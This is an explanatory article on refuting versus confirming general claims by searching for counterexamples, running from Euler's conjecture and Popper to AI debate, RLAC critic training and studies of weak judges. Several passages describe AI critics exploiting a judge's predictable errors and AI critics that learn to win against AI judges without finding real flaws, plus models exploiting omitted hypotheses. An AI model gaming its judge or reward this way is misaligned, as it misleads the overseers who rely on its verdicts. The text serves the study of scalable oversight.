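# Refuting and confirming general claims by searching for counterexamples

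## Why one case can refute a general claim but not confirm it

A general claim is a statement about many cases at once, such as "this program sorts every list correctly" or "at least 95% of these medical reports give the patient's age". AI systems often make such claims, and the person who has to act on one usually cannot check every case. One remedy is to have a second AI system look for a case where the claim fails. How much this helps depends on logic and on a branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to check an answer.

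The first example is a universal claim, meaning a claim that every case in a stated domain has a certain property. A case is one item that the claim covers, such as one list or one report. The second example is a statistical claim, which is about a rate, a majority, an average or a distribution over the cases and can be true despite some exceptions.

### The form of a universal claim

Logicians write a universal claim as "for every x, if H(x) then P(x)", where x is a case, H is the condition a case must meet for the claim to apply, and P is the property it should then have. For the sorting program, H(x) means that x is a list of numbers, and P(x) means that the program returns the same numbers in order. The negation replaces "for every" with "there is" and becomes "there is an x such that H(x) is true and P(x) is false". Refuting the claim therefore takes only one such case, called a counterexample.

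*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to test AI models. The claims it tests are about programs that people submitted to programming contests. H(x) means that x obeys the input rules of the contest problem, and P(x) means that the submitted program gives the right output on x. The test checks the rules with a script, and checks the output by running the submission alongside a program known to be correct. It doesn't matter how the model found x or how odd x is, but an input that breaks the rules doesn't count, however badly the program handles it.

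Number theory has a famous example. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. A case here is an exponent n above 2, together with two or more positive whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and a positive whole number b. H means that $a_1^n + \dots + a_k^n = b^n$, and P means that k is at least n. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, ran a direct search on a CDC 6600 computer and reported four fifth powers that add up to a fifth power:

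| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| $27^5$ | 14,348,907 |
| $84^5$ | 4,182,119,424 |
| $110^5$ | 16,105,100,000 |
| $133^5$ | 41,615,795,893 |
| Sum | 61,917,364,224 |
| $144^5$ | 61,917,364,224 |

The last two lines agree, so H is true. There are four terms and the exponent is five, so P is false, which refutes the conjecture. The paper reports this in two sentences. Readers can check the arithmetic by hand, without trusting the authors or their computer.

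Finding such a case may be far harder than checking it. Braun (2026), in *The fourth known primitive solution...*, used about 10.5 million processor-hours over nine months to find one more solution that is not a multiple of an earlier one. Checking it takes a few multiplications. One of its four terms is negative, so it fails H and would not have refuted Euler's claim about positive numbers. The 1966 case has exponent 5, so it refutes the claim about all exponents but leaves open the narrower claim about exponent 4. Noam Elkies refuted that claim separately by proving that fourth powers have infinitely many counterexamples.

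### Popper's asymmetry

The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry central to his account of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). Seeing many white swans does not prove that all swans are white, since the next one may be black, but seeing one black swan proves the claim false. Observation can therefore falsify a universal law but cannot verify it unless every case has been observed.

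Popper meant this as a point about logic, and it holds exactly only in logic. In practice, someone has to accept the report of a black swan, and the report may be wrong because the bird was dyed or was actually a goose. Similarly, a brick pulled upwards by a string doesn't refute the law of gravitation. Euler's conjecture is unusually clear-cut because arithmetic leaves little to dispute. Many claims that people would like to check with AI critics are much less clear-cut.

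The swan argument also depends on there being more swans than anyone can check. With an archive of 1,000 contracts, a patient reader can confirm a universal claim by checking every one. For finite domains, then, the asymmetry must be about effort, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim but confirming it requires checking every case.

### Short certificates

Suppose any case can be written in n binary digits and a single case is quick to test. There may still be $2^n$ cases. For n = 300 that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, too many for anyone to test. The checker wants a certificate, which is a piece of evidence that someone with limited time can verify without help.

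Complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, sorts yes-or-no questions by their certificates. A question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. "Does this universal claim hold for all $2^n$ cases?" is a coNP question because a counterexample certifies the "no".

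The "yes" answers also have short certificates if and only if NP equals coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they are right, no general format can give every true universal claim of this kind a short, checkable confirmation.

This is a conjecture, and a stronger one than the better-known conjecture that P differs from NP (P being the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without any help). If P equalled NP, then NP would also equal coNP. But NP could equal coNP even if P differed from NP, so a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether NP and coNP differ. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, described P versus NP as still publicly unsettled on 28 November 2026, with most computer scientists expecting the two to differ. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had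 each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, researchers have considered that problem a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

The conjecture is also about the worst case. It implies that some true universal claims have no short certificate in any given format, but it does not establish whether a particular claim is among them. Plenty of universal claims have very short proofs. "For every whole number n, the number $n^2 + n$ is even" covers infinitely many cases, and it is true because $n^2 + n = n(n+1)$ and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Similarly, to show that no whole number from 2 to 100 divides 10,403, one could try all 99 divisors, or note that 10,403 = 101 × 103 and that both factors are prime. It is therefore reasonable to look for a short proof of a universal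 claim, but not to count on finding one.

### One number apart

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem illustrates both refuting and confirming a general claim. The problem is whether each whole number from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, all get the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is possible for n up to 7824 and impossible from 7825 on.

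The claim "every red-blue colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7824 contains a one-coloured Pythagorean triple" is false, and a single colouring without such a triple refutes it. A computer can check that colouring in a second. With 7825 in place of 7824, the claim is true, but it has to hold for all $2^{7825}$ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

To prove it, Heule and colleagues translated the question into a formula of propositional logic and split the search into a million parts. For each part, a solver produced a proof that it contains no good colouring. The work took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 cores, and the proofs filled almost 200 terabytes. The team published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes for others to check. It holds instructions for splitting the problem, from which a computer can regenerate the proofs in about 13,000 processor-hours and check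 them in another 16,000. In practice, this requires a computing cluster.

Later that year *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) described a second check, with a checking program that had itself been proved correct. The regenerated proofs came to 175 terabytes, and to 389 after conversion into a more detailed format. Even this check assumes that the original translation into logic was right. (The translation program was 19 lines long, so a person could at least read it.)

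In every good colouring of the numbers up to 7824, the numbers 5180 and 5865 share one colour, while 625 and 7800 share the other. Since $5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2$ and $625^2 + 7800^2 = 7825^2$, either colour for 7825 completes a one-coloured triple, so no good colouring reaches 7825. This explanation is short, but it depends on another universal claim, about every good colouring up to 7824, and the support for that claim is the heavy computation.

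The proof may not have to be enormous. Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists. The example shows how much more work it can take in practice to confirm a general claim than to refute one, with the best methods a strong team had at the time.

### "All", "most" and "95%"

People often mistakenly apply this reasoning to statistical claims. One counterexample refutes a claim about "all" cases, but not a claim about "most" or "95%" of them, because those claims allow for exceptions. The table shows how many documents someone would have to present to settle different claims about an archive of 1,000.

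| Claim about 1,000 documents | Documents with the property needed to confirm it | Documents without the property needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| All have the property | 1,000 | 1 |
| At least 95% have it | 950 | 51 |
| Most (more than half) have it | 501 | 500 |
| At least one has it | 1 | 1,000 |

The two numbers in each row add up to 1,001. In general, k good cases confirm the claim "at least k of N cases have the property", and N − k + 1 bad ones refute it. One bad case is therefore enough to refute "all", but confirming or refuting "most" takes about half the cases. The number of exceptions needed to refute a percentage also grows with the archive. For example, refuting "at least 95%" for a million documents takes 50,001 exceptions. People therefore normally test such claims by random sampling, which gives an answer with a known chance of error.

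How much a single counterexample counts against a claim therefore depends on the claim's wording. One report that omits the patient's age refutes "every report gives the patient's age" but is only weak evidence against "nearly every report does".

### Proposer, critic and judge

In the AI version, a proposer makes and defends the general claim. A critic looks for counterexamples and earns a reward for valid ones. A judge, who may be a person or a model weaker than both the proposer and the critic, decides whether each counterexample is valid. The proposer and critic are usually AI systems and may be copies of the same one.

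The best-known version comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information; that system wins and the other loses. The debates are meant for training, because systems that face a capable opponent should learn to give answers that withstand its objections.

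In one example, Alice and Bob debate before a judge where someone should go on holiday. Alice says "Alaska". Her answer names one place, but as a recommendation it implies a universal claim, that no available destination is better. Bob needs only one counterexample to refute it, and offers Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which would make Bali unavailable and so not a counterexample. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to consider only this disputed line of argument, not every possible destination.

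Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. For universal claims, part of the hope follows from logic, because a false universal claim always has a counterexample. An honest critic therefore always has something short to point to, though the critic may not find it and the judge may not recognise it.

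The 2018 paper also did not work out how rational players would behave under these rewards, as *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out. Later theory has partly addressed this. For example, the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) give the side that argues for the correct answer the higher expected payoff.

The judge's task is harder when the claim is true. The proposer may then have no short proof to show, and an honest critic has no counterexample, so the judge learns only that the critic offered none. A counterexample refutes the claim no matter who produced it or why. The critic's failure to produce one supports the claim only to the extent that this critic, with this budget and these rewards, was likely to find a counterexample if one existed.

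The chance of finding an existing counterexample can be low even after a long search. Heule and colleagues split the problem of colouring the numbers up to 7824 into a million parts, and found that all the good colourings lay in a single part. Someone testing the false claim that no good colouring exists could have searched the other 999,999 parts without a mistake and found no counterexample.

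## Stating the claim and settling disputed counterexamples

When Alice and Bob debated the holiday, they ended up arguing about whether Bali was available to a traveller whose passport had not yet arrived. Nobody had said beforehand what "available" meant. Bali was a counterexample to Alice's claim if it meant a place the traveller could reach this summer, but not if it meant a place they could reach this week. Two sides can usually agree on such a definition before a search, but it is much harder afterwards because each side knows which definition makes it win.

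### What to write down before the search

A claim is ready for a critic once the written condition H and property P are detailed enough for a stranger to apply. "Every report gives the patient's age" is not detailed enough, because a report might give a date of birth instead, describe "a woman in her sixties", or concern a water sample with no patient. The table shows one way to settle these points for an archive of 1,000 reports.

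| What to fix | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| Domain (H) | All 1,000 files in the archive on a given date, except those that concern no patient |
| Property (P) | The report states an age, or both a date of birth and a date of examination |
| Tolerated exceptions | None |
| Edge cases | "Two days old" counts as an age; "in her sixties" does not |
| Background assumptions | The scanned text matches the paper original |
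| Who rules on a case | A script where it finds a date or an age; a named clinician for the rest |

The entry on exceptions determines whether the claim is universal or statistical. The edge cases matter because a critic will probably try them first. For a sorting program, they include the empty list and a list with one number.

The best choice for the last entry is a validator, a program or other outside check that settles a single case without anyone's judgement. The validator for the contest programs in the previous section consists of a script and a reference program. Most claims about documents, designs or policies need a judge for at least some cases.

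No list of edge cases is complete, so the parties also need a default for unforeseen ones. The simplest default is to judge the claim as written. This makes some refutations petty, but after a petty refutation the proposer usually only has to reword the claim. If the parties instead judge the claim by what the proposer "really meant", the proposer can answer every counterexample by saying that they meant something else.

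### Ways to keep a claim despite a counterexample

The philosopher Imre Lakatos called this kind of escape "monster-barring" in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue in which a teacher and students discuss Euler's formula for polyhedra. According to the formula, a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One student then offers a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it, which has twice as many of each and gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student replies that it is a monster, not a polyhedron, and produces a definition that excludes it. When someone offers two tetrahedra joined at a corner (7 − 12 + 8 = 3), the definition changes again.

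Monster-barring leaves the wording of a claim unchanged while the claim covers less and less, so someone who has already relied on the formula for hollow solids gets no warning. Lakatos also described more candid responses, such as openly restricting the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That restriction is safe, but it excludes many dented solids for which the formula holds.

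A better response is to find the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample. The proof in the dialogue removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This can't work for the hollow cube, whose inner and outer surfaces are separate. The formula can then be restricted to solids whose surface does stretch flat this way. This excludes the hollow cube because the proof fails for it, and it keeps many of the dented solids. An AI proposer that has argued for its claim can use a counterexample in the same way.

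Some claims are hard to refute because it is unclear how many exceptions they allow. "Birds fly" is what linguists call a generic, a general statement without "all", "most" or a number. People accept it even though penguins don't fly. Philosophers of language, including Sarah-Jane Leslie, have pointed out that generics can't be read simply as claims about most cases. Most people accept "ducks lay eggs" and reject "ducks are female". Yet every duck that lays eggs is female, so at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs, and no minimum percentage could make the first statement true and the second false.

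AI systems often write generics, such as "the function returns a sorted list" or "customers prefer the shorter form". If a critic finds an exception, the proposer can answer that it never meant every case, just as "birds fly" allows for penguins. Before the search, someone has to restate the generic as a claim about every case or about how often it holds.

A third way to defend a claim against a counterexample is to blame a background assumption instead. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody tests a hypothesis in isolation, and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued for a more sweeping version in 1951. A prediction O follows from the hypothesis T together with background assumptions A. If O turns out false, logic shows only that T and A are not both true, not which one to give up.

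Astronomers have met both possibilities. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers rejected the assumption that all the large planets were known, and in 1846 they found Neptune about where the theory implied another planet should be. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers looked for another planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and this time Newton's theory was wrong. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

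Blaming an assumption is sometimes right, so a rule against it would be too strict. In the contest-program tests, for instance, a bug in the reference program could make a correct submission look wrong. A workable rule is that the counterexample stands until the proposer names the faulty assumption and provides evidence that does not depend on the disputed claim, such as the sighting of Neptune.

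### Literal refutations

Even mathematicians, who state their claims more carefully than almost anyone, leave conditions out. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how often AI systems exploit these omissions. They built OpenConjecture, a dataset of conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, and filtered out those that looked already settled. From the remaining 1,924, they drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each. The random sample was useful in itself because most earlier reports of AI results in mathematics had been about selected successes.

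Three OpenAI models then worked on the sample in turn. The first received the whole paper, could search the web, and could answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". Only unresolved conjectures went to the next model, which received the earlier attempts and an extract of the relevant definitions but could not search the web.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Unresolved | Median cost per conjecture |
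|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 | $1.71 |
| All | | 200 | 70 | 55 | 75 | |

If every run had cost the median, the total would have been about $400. The first pass cost more than the second mainly because the model read so much, running a median of 40 web searches per conjecture.

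A fresh copy of the model that had produced each answer then reviewed it. These reviewers accepted 84% of the answers, including all 17 from the third pass and 80 to 85% of those from the first two. Jenne and colleagues did not ask experts to check the answers, and they warn that such a reviewer may make the same mathematical errors as the solver. They therefore don't count the 125 answers as 125 solved problems.

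They also had the models classify the counterexamples that passed. In the first two passes, about 60% were "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. The rest were standard constructions built from such examples. In the third pass, five of the six needed a choice that the reviewing model did not consider obvious. It seems that researchers often pose conjectures without first going through the standard list. Jenne and colleagues suggest this is because papers also contain conjectures that nobody has yet tried hard to settle.

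Some of the counterexamples were so simple that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures had probably never meant to include them. For one conjecture in number theory, the model offered the trivial group, which has a single element. For another, it offered a graph with a single vertex, which its own output labelled a "literal counterexample". When Jenne and colleagues used the models to assess whether each case might have been implicitly excluded, the answer was yes for "a significant portion" of the counterexamples from the first two passes. One such review described the result as "exploitation of a missing projectivity/properness hypothesis", meaning that the conjecture left out a condition that geometers often take for granted.

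For example, "Every finite group has an element of prime order" is false, because the only element of the trivial group has order 1, which is not prime. "Every finite group with more than one element has an element of prime order" is a standard theorem. Someone who writes the first sentence almost certainly means the second, so the trivial group is a counterexample to the sentence as written but not to the theorem.

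This happened even though the instructions for all three passes told the models to read the conjecture in the spirit the authors intended. Jenne and colleagues also had a model gather the definitions and assumptions behind each conjecture, and tried several prompts and stronger models. A reviewing model often still found the result incomplete, partly because authors leave out assumptions that their colleagues would supply without thinking. Gathering every assumption is probably even harder for a claim such as "this policy treats all applicants fairly" than for published mathematics.

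Literal refutations have some value because they show the proposer which condition is missing, but stopping there can leave the intended claim untested. In this study, the stronger models did not receive conjectures that already had a proposed counterexample, so when a trivial case refuted a conjecture, the later passes never tested the intended version.

### Which hypotheses a refutation must keep

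Critics can change the claim too, by refuting something slightly different from what the proposer said. Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, has a rule against this. The paper presents more than 15 counterexamples that GPT Pro models found over twelve months, and invites others to add to the collection, which is called Count Ex Machina. A counterexample has to meet three criteria:

1. The refuted statement appeared in public before anyone looked for the counterexample.
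2. The refutation keeps all of the original hypotheses and quantifiers.
3. Others can verify the refutation independently, for example by exact arithmetic or with a proof-checking program.

The first criterion stops people from inventing a weak claim just to refute it. The second is deliberately strict. Sra concedes that a modified statement may be more natural, but accepts a refutation of it only if the modified statement was already public. All three criteria also apply to AI critics, with a dated copy of the claim replacing publication.

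One group of examples in the collection shows that a counterexample can refute some claims and leave closely related ones open. In 2009 Julius Borcea and Petter Brändén asked four closely related questions about a class of polynomials. A single polynomial shows that the answer to two of them is no. It has the properties the other two ask about, so it doesn't settle them, and each needed its own counterexample.

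A dispute over the second criterion arose in August 2026, when OpenAI announced a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians associate each group with an algebra, called its group von Neumann algebra, which often doesn't determine the group. Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that it does if the group meets two conditions. One is a form of rigidity called property (T). The other, called ICC for "infinite conjugacy classes", requires that for every element x except the identity, the products $gxg^{-1}$ take infinitely many values as g runs through the group. A counterexample is therefore a pair of different groups with the same algebra, at least one of which meets both conditions.

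An internal OpenAI model produced infinitely many such groups. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI also published a proof that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, with no step left unproved. Sra nevertheless writes in a footnote that the disproof is "allegedly" invalid because the model used a group with an infinite centre without saying so. If x is in the centre, it commutes with every element g of the group, so $gxg^{-1} = x$ and the products take only one value. A group with an infinite centre therefore fails the ICC condition, and the conjecture does not apply to it.

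In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, posted the abstract of a paper that raised an objection at length. Its author traced OpenAI's construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code, reported two independent failures, and checked both in Lean as well. The abstract concludes that the conjecture remains open.

So each side had a proof that Lean accepted. This is possible because Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, while people have to check whether that statement means what they think it does. If neither set of code has gaps, the two must prove different things, and someone has to read the definitions to tell which one is about Connes's conjecture.

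The conjecture is false in any case, because there are other counterexamples. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, built a different pair of groups with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and proved that both meet the ICC condition. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a manuscript on Anthropic's website, gives another pair and also proves the disputed condition. Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as ICC, as does Weisstein's encyclopedia entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, which records the conjecture as disproved. The objection was therefore wrong about the conjecture and probably about OpenAI's groups.

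When the parties disagree about whether a counterexample meets the claim's conditions, it is worth letting the critic submit a second one that clearly does. This can settle the matter faster than more argument about the first.

Zhou explains that mathematicians had come to regard the original conjecture as too broad, and that Cyril Houdayer had formulated a narrower one in 2023 for "higher rank lattices", the kind of group that had motivated Connes. The new counterexamples do not refute the narrower conjecture. Unlike monster-barring, this amendment openly changes the wording of the claim, so its survival can't be mistaken for the original's.

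### When the critic looks for the judge's mistakes

Even with a perfectly clear claim, a judge sometimes gets a case wrong. Suppose that a claim about 1,000 contracts is true, and that for each contract there is a 0.1% chance, independent of the others, that the judge would wrongly accept it as a counterexample. If someone picks a contract at random, the judge errs once in a thousand times. But a critic doesn't pick at random. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 good contracts would fool the judge is

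$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

A critic that can predict the judge's mistakes, or can keep submitting contracts until one succeeds, will therefore get this true claim rejected 63% of the time. It can do so without fabricating a flaw or even intending to deceive, because a critic that sincerely submits whatever looks most like a counterexample may choose the same contract.

If three judges make independent errors, their majority decision is much more reliable than a single judge's. The majority is wrong only when at least two judges are wrong about the same contract, which has a probability of $3 \times 0.001^2 \times 0.999 + 0.001^3$, or about three in a million.

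| Good cases to choose from | Chance that some case fools one judge | Chance that some case fools a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The protection weakens as the domain grows, and with a million cases the critic is again very likely to succeed. Requiring all three judges to agree would let through fewer false counterexamples, but it would also reject more real ones. If each judge independently misses a real counterexample 10% of the time, a majority vote misses 2.8% of them and a unanimous vote misses 27%.

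Selection also helps an honest critic. If a false claim has several counterexamples, the critic can submit the clearest one first and try the next if the judge misses it. With three counterexamples and a 10% chance of missing each, the judge misses all of them one time in a thousand. So the greater danger of letting a critic choose which cases to submit is that the judge will reject true claims, at least when the judge's errors are independent from case to case.

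Judges' errors may well not be independent. If all three judges make the same mistakes, because they had the same training or rely on the same misleading summary, the majority is wrong whenever one judge is. The chance of at least one wrong verdict in 1,000 contracts is then back at 63%. If they share only half of their errors, it is still about 39%. Shared errors are an obvious concern when the judges are copies of one AI model, and also in the OpenConjecture study, where the same model was both solver and reviewer.

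Human judges share errors too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that people's biases can lead to systematic errors when they evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect systematic, undetected errors in research tasks without clear criteria for success. An online version of the paper adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Three agreeing verdicts from judges with the same blind spot are correlated in this way.

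*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to allow for human errors when nobody knows which answers are wrong. It assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Bob, the critic, may then choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when she had an argument that survives any such replacement. Such an argument also survives the judge's actual errors, if they are as rare as assumed.

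The rule is very demanding for universal claims. If there are 1,000 equally likely questions, one for each contract, and ε is 0.1%, Bob may overturn the verdict on one contract of his choice. That is enough to refute any claim about all the contracts, unless Alice can establish the verdict another way, for instance through several smaller questions about the contract's clauses. A commenter on the post similarly objected that the questions that matter to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could replace every answer Alice needs.

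The value of ε also depends on which questions it is measured on. A judge may be right 99.9% of the time on the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that nearly all lie within the remaining 0.1%. The post concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety, though it notes that the debates show which questions debaters actually reach.

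That suggests a practical test: measure the judge's error rate on the cases that critics submit by giving a random sample of them a more careful and more expensive review. The post's reply to another comment also suggests using larger teams with more expertise and time to learn something about ε. Limiting submissions also helps if the critic cannot predict the judge's errors. In the contract example, such a critic, limited to ten cases, will get a true claim rejected about 1% of the time. The limit does nothing against a critic that can predict the errors, so a validator is much better protection in that case.

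### Ruling on a counterexample

The judge or validator should compare the case with the claim as written, before anyone discusses what the proposer intended. This comparison has three possible outcomes.

The judge rejects the counterexample if the case does not satisfy H or turns out to have P. The claim then stands unchanged, and the critic continues with its remaining budget. The judge must cite the written condition that decides the matter. Rejecting a case only because it seems unfair, with no such condition to cite, would be monster-barring by the judge.

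If the case meets H and lacks P, the claim is false as written and the critic earns its reward, even if the case is just the trivial group. The proposer may then offer an amended claim, which should add a general condition, such as "with more than one element", rather than just exclude that one case. Whoever wants to rely on the claim has to confirm that the narrower version is still useful, and then the critic searches again. If the amendment only narrows the domain, the cases the critic has already checked still count, though there may be few of them if the search stopped at the first easy counterexample.

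If the proposer has no amendment, or only amendments too narrow to be useful, the claim is refuted for good, and anyone who has to act on it should treat it as false. A weaker claim, such as that at least 95% of the reports give an age, may still be true. But it needs its own test, because the reports a critic picked out are weak evidence about the rest.

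## Rewarding a critic for finding counterexamples

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Developers can use it to train a critic to find counterexamples and a proposer to make claims that survive the search. In experiments so far, this has worked well when a validator decides each case, but critics judged by an AI have also learned to win without finding real flaws.

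### From checking everything to checking the worst case

Suppose a proposer writes a short biography containing 20 factual statements and claims that all of them are correct. Let R(c) be 1 if statement c is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\prod_c R(c) = \min_c R(c),$$

because both sides are 1 if every statement is correct and 0 if even one is wrong. To work out the product, someone has to check all 20 statements. To work out the minimum, it is enough to check the worst one, provided someone can say which one that is.

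*RLAC* (2025), short for "Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic", gives this job to a critic. The critic picks the statement c that it thinks most likely to be wrong, and a validator checks only that one. Training then looks for

$$\max_{\text{proposer}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; \mathbb{E}[R(c)],$$

which means that the proposer tries to make the expected value of R(c) as high as possible while the critic tries to make it as low as possible.

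This is equivalent to checking everything only if the critic always finds a wrong statement when there is one. If the critic instead picks a statement at random, and k of the 20 are wrong, the proposer's expected reward is 1 − k/20, the share of correct statements. A random critic therefore trains the proposer to make a statistical claim true ("most of these statements are correct"), while a perfect critic trains it to make the universal claim true. With one wrong statement, the proposer loses 5% of its expected reward against the random critic, 60% against a critic that finds the error 60% of the time, and all of it against the perfect critic.

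### RLAC step by step

In the biography experiment, the proposer and the critic start as copies of the same small open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The proposer writes ten biographies of each of 120 people.
2. The critic reads each biography and makes four attempts to name a false statement in it.
3. The validator, a program called FactScore, checks whether the statement really appears in the biography and whether it is correct according to Wikipedia.
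4. If the statement is there and is wrong, the critic gets 1 and the proposer gets 0. If it is correct, the proposer gets 1 and the critic gets 0. The critic also gets nothing for a statement that the biography doesn't contain.
5. Both models learn from the results.

The learning step uses direct preference optimisation, a method that compares a better text $a^+$ with a worse one $a^-$. It adjusts the model to reduce

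$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right).$$

π(a) is the probability that the model writes text a, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is that probability for a fixed reference copy. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how much a given change in the probabilities counts. Reducing this quantity makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one. The proposer's better texts are biographies that passed the check, and its worse ones are biographies that failed. The critic's better texts are the statements that turned out to be real errors, and its worse ones are all its other attempts.

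Each comparison needs one text that succeeded and one that failed. If all ten biographies of a person pass, the proposer learns nothing from them. Likewise, if all four of the critic's attempts on a biography fail, the critic learns nothing from that biography. The critic therefore learns little when errors are very rare, a problem discussed in a later section.

The table shows the larger model's results when writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 other people. The score is the share of facts that are correct. ArmoRM is a fixed reward model that scores the whole text without looking anything up, and FactTune-FS checks every fact.

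| Training method | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Score | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better than checking every fact, with less than a fifth of the checks. Its score first dipped to 0.641, before the critic had learned to recognise errors. FactScore both provided the rewards and measured the results, so any errors it misses would go undetected in both.

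The biographies still contain about three wrong facts each, so the claim "every fact in this biography is correct" would be false for many of them, probably most. Training against a critic made errors rarer, but readers can't assume that a text from the trained proposer has none.

In a second experiment, the proposer wrote programs and the critic wrote test inputs for them. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests during training, far fewer than the 7.86 million run by a method that used a fixed set of tests. Its average score on programming benchmarks was 56.6, slightly higher than the 55.9 for the fixed tests and 55.1 for the untrained model.

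This training depends on the validator's accuracy. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's answers with random ones in the biography experiment, the smaller model's score fell to 0.607, below the 0.619 it had before any training. The validator doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the programming experiment it was somewhat unreliable, and the proposer still improved.

### When a judge takes the validator's place

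Many claims have no validator, so a judge must decide whether the critic is right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the proposer. They trained no models, and they used tasks with known answers so that they could check the judge's verdicts. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

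The proposer writes a solution, and the critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. In a full debate, both make further speeches before the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The main comparison is with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The study scores judges by macro-F1. For correct solutions, F1 combines the share of a judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions it recognises. Macro-F1 averages this F1 with the F1 for wrong solutions. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it never recognises a wrong solution. The scores below come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal.

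| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
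| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

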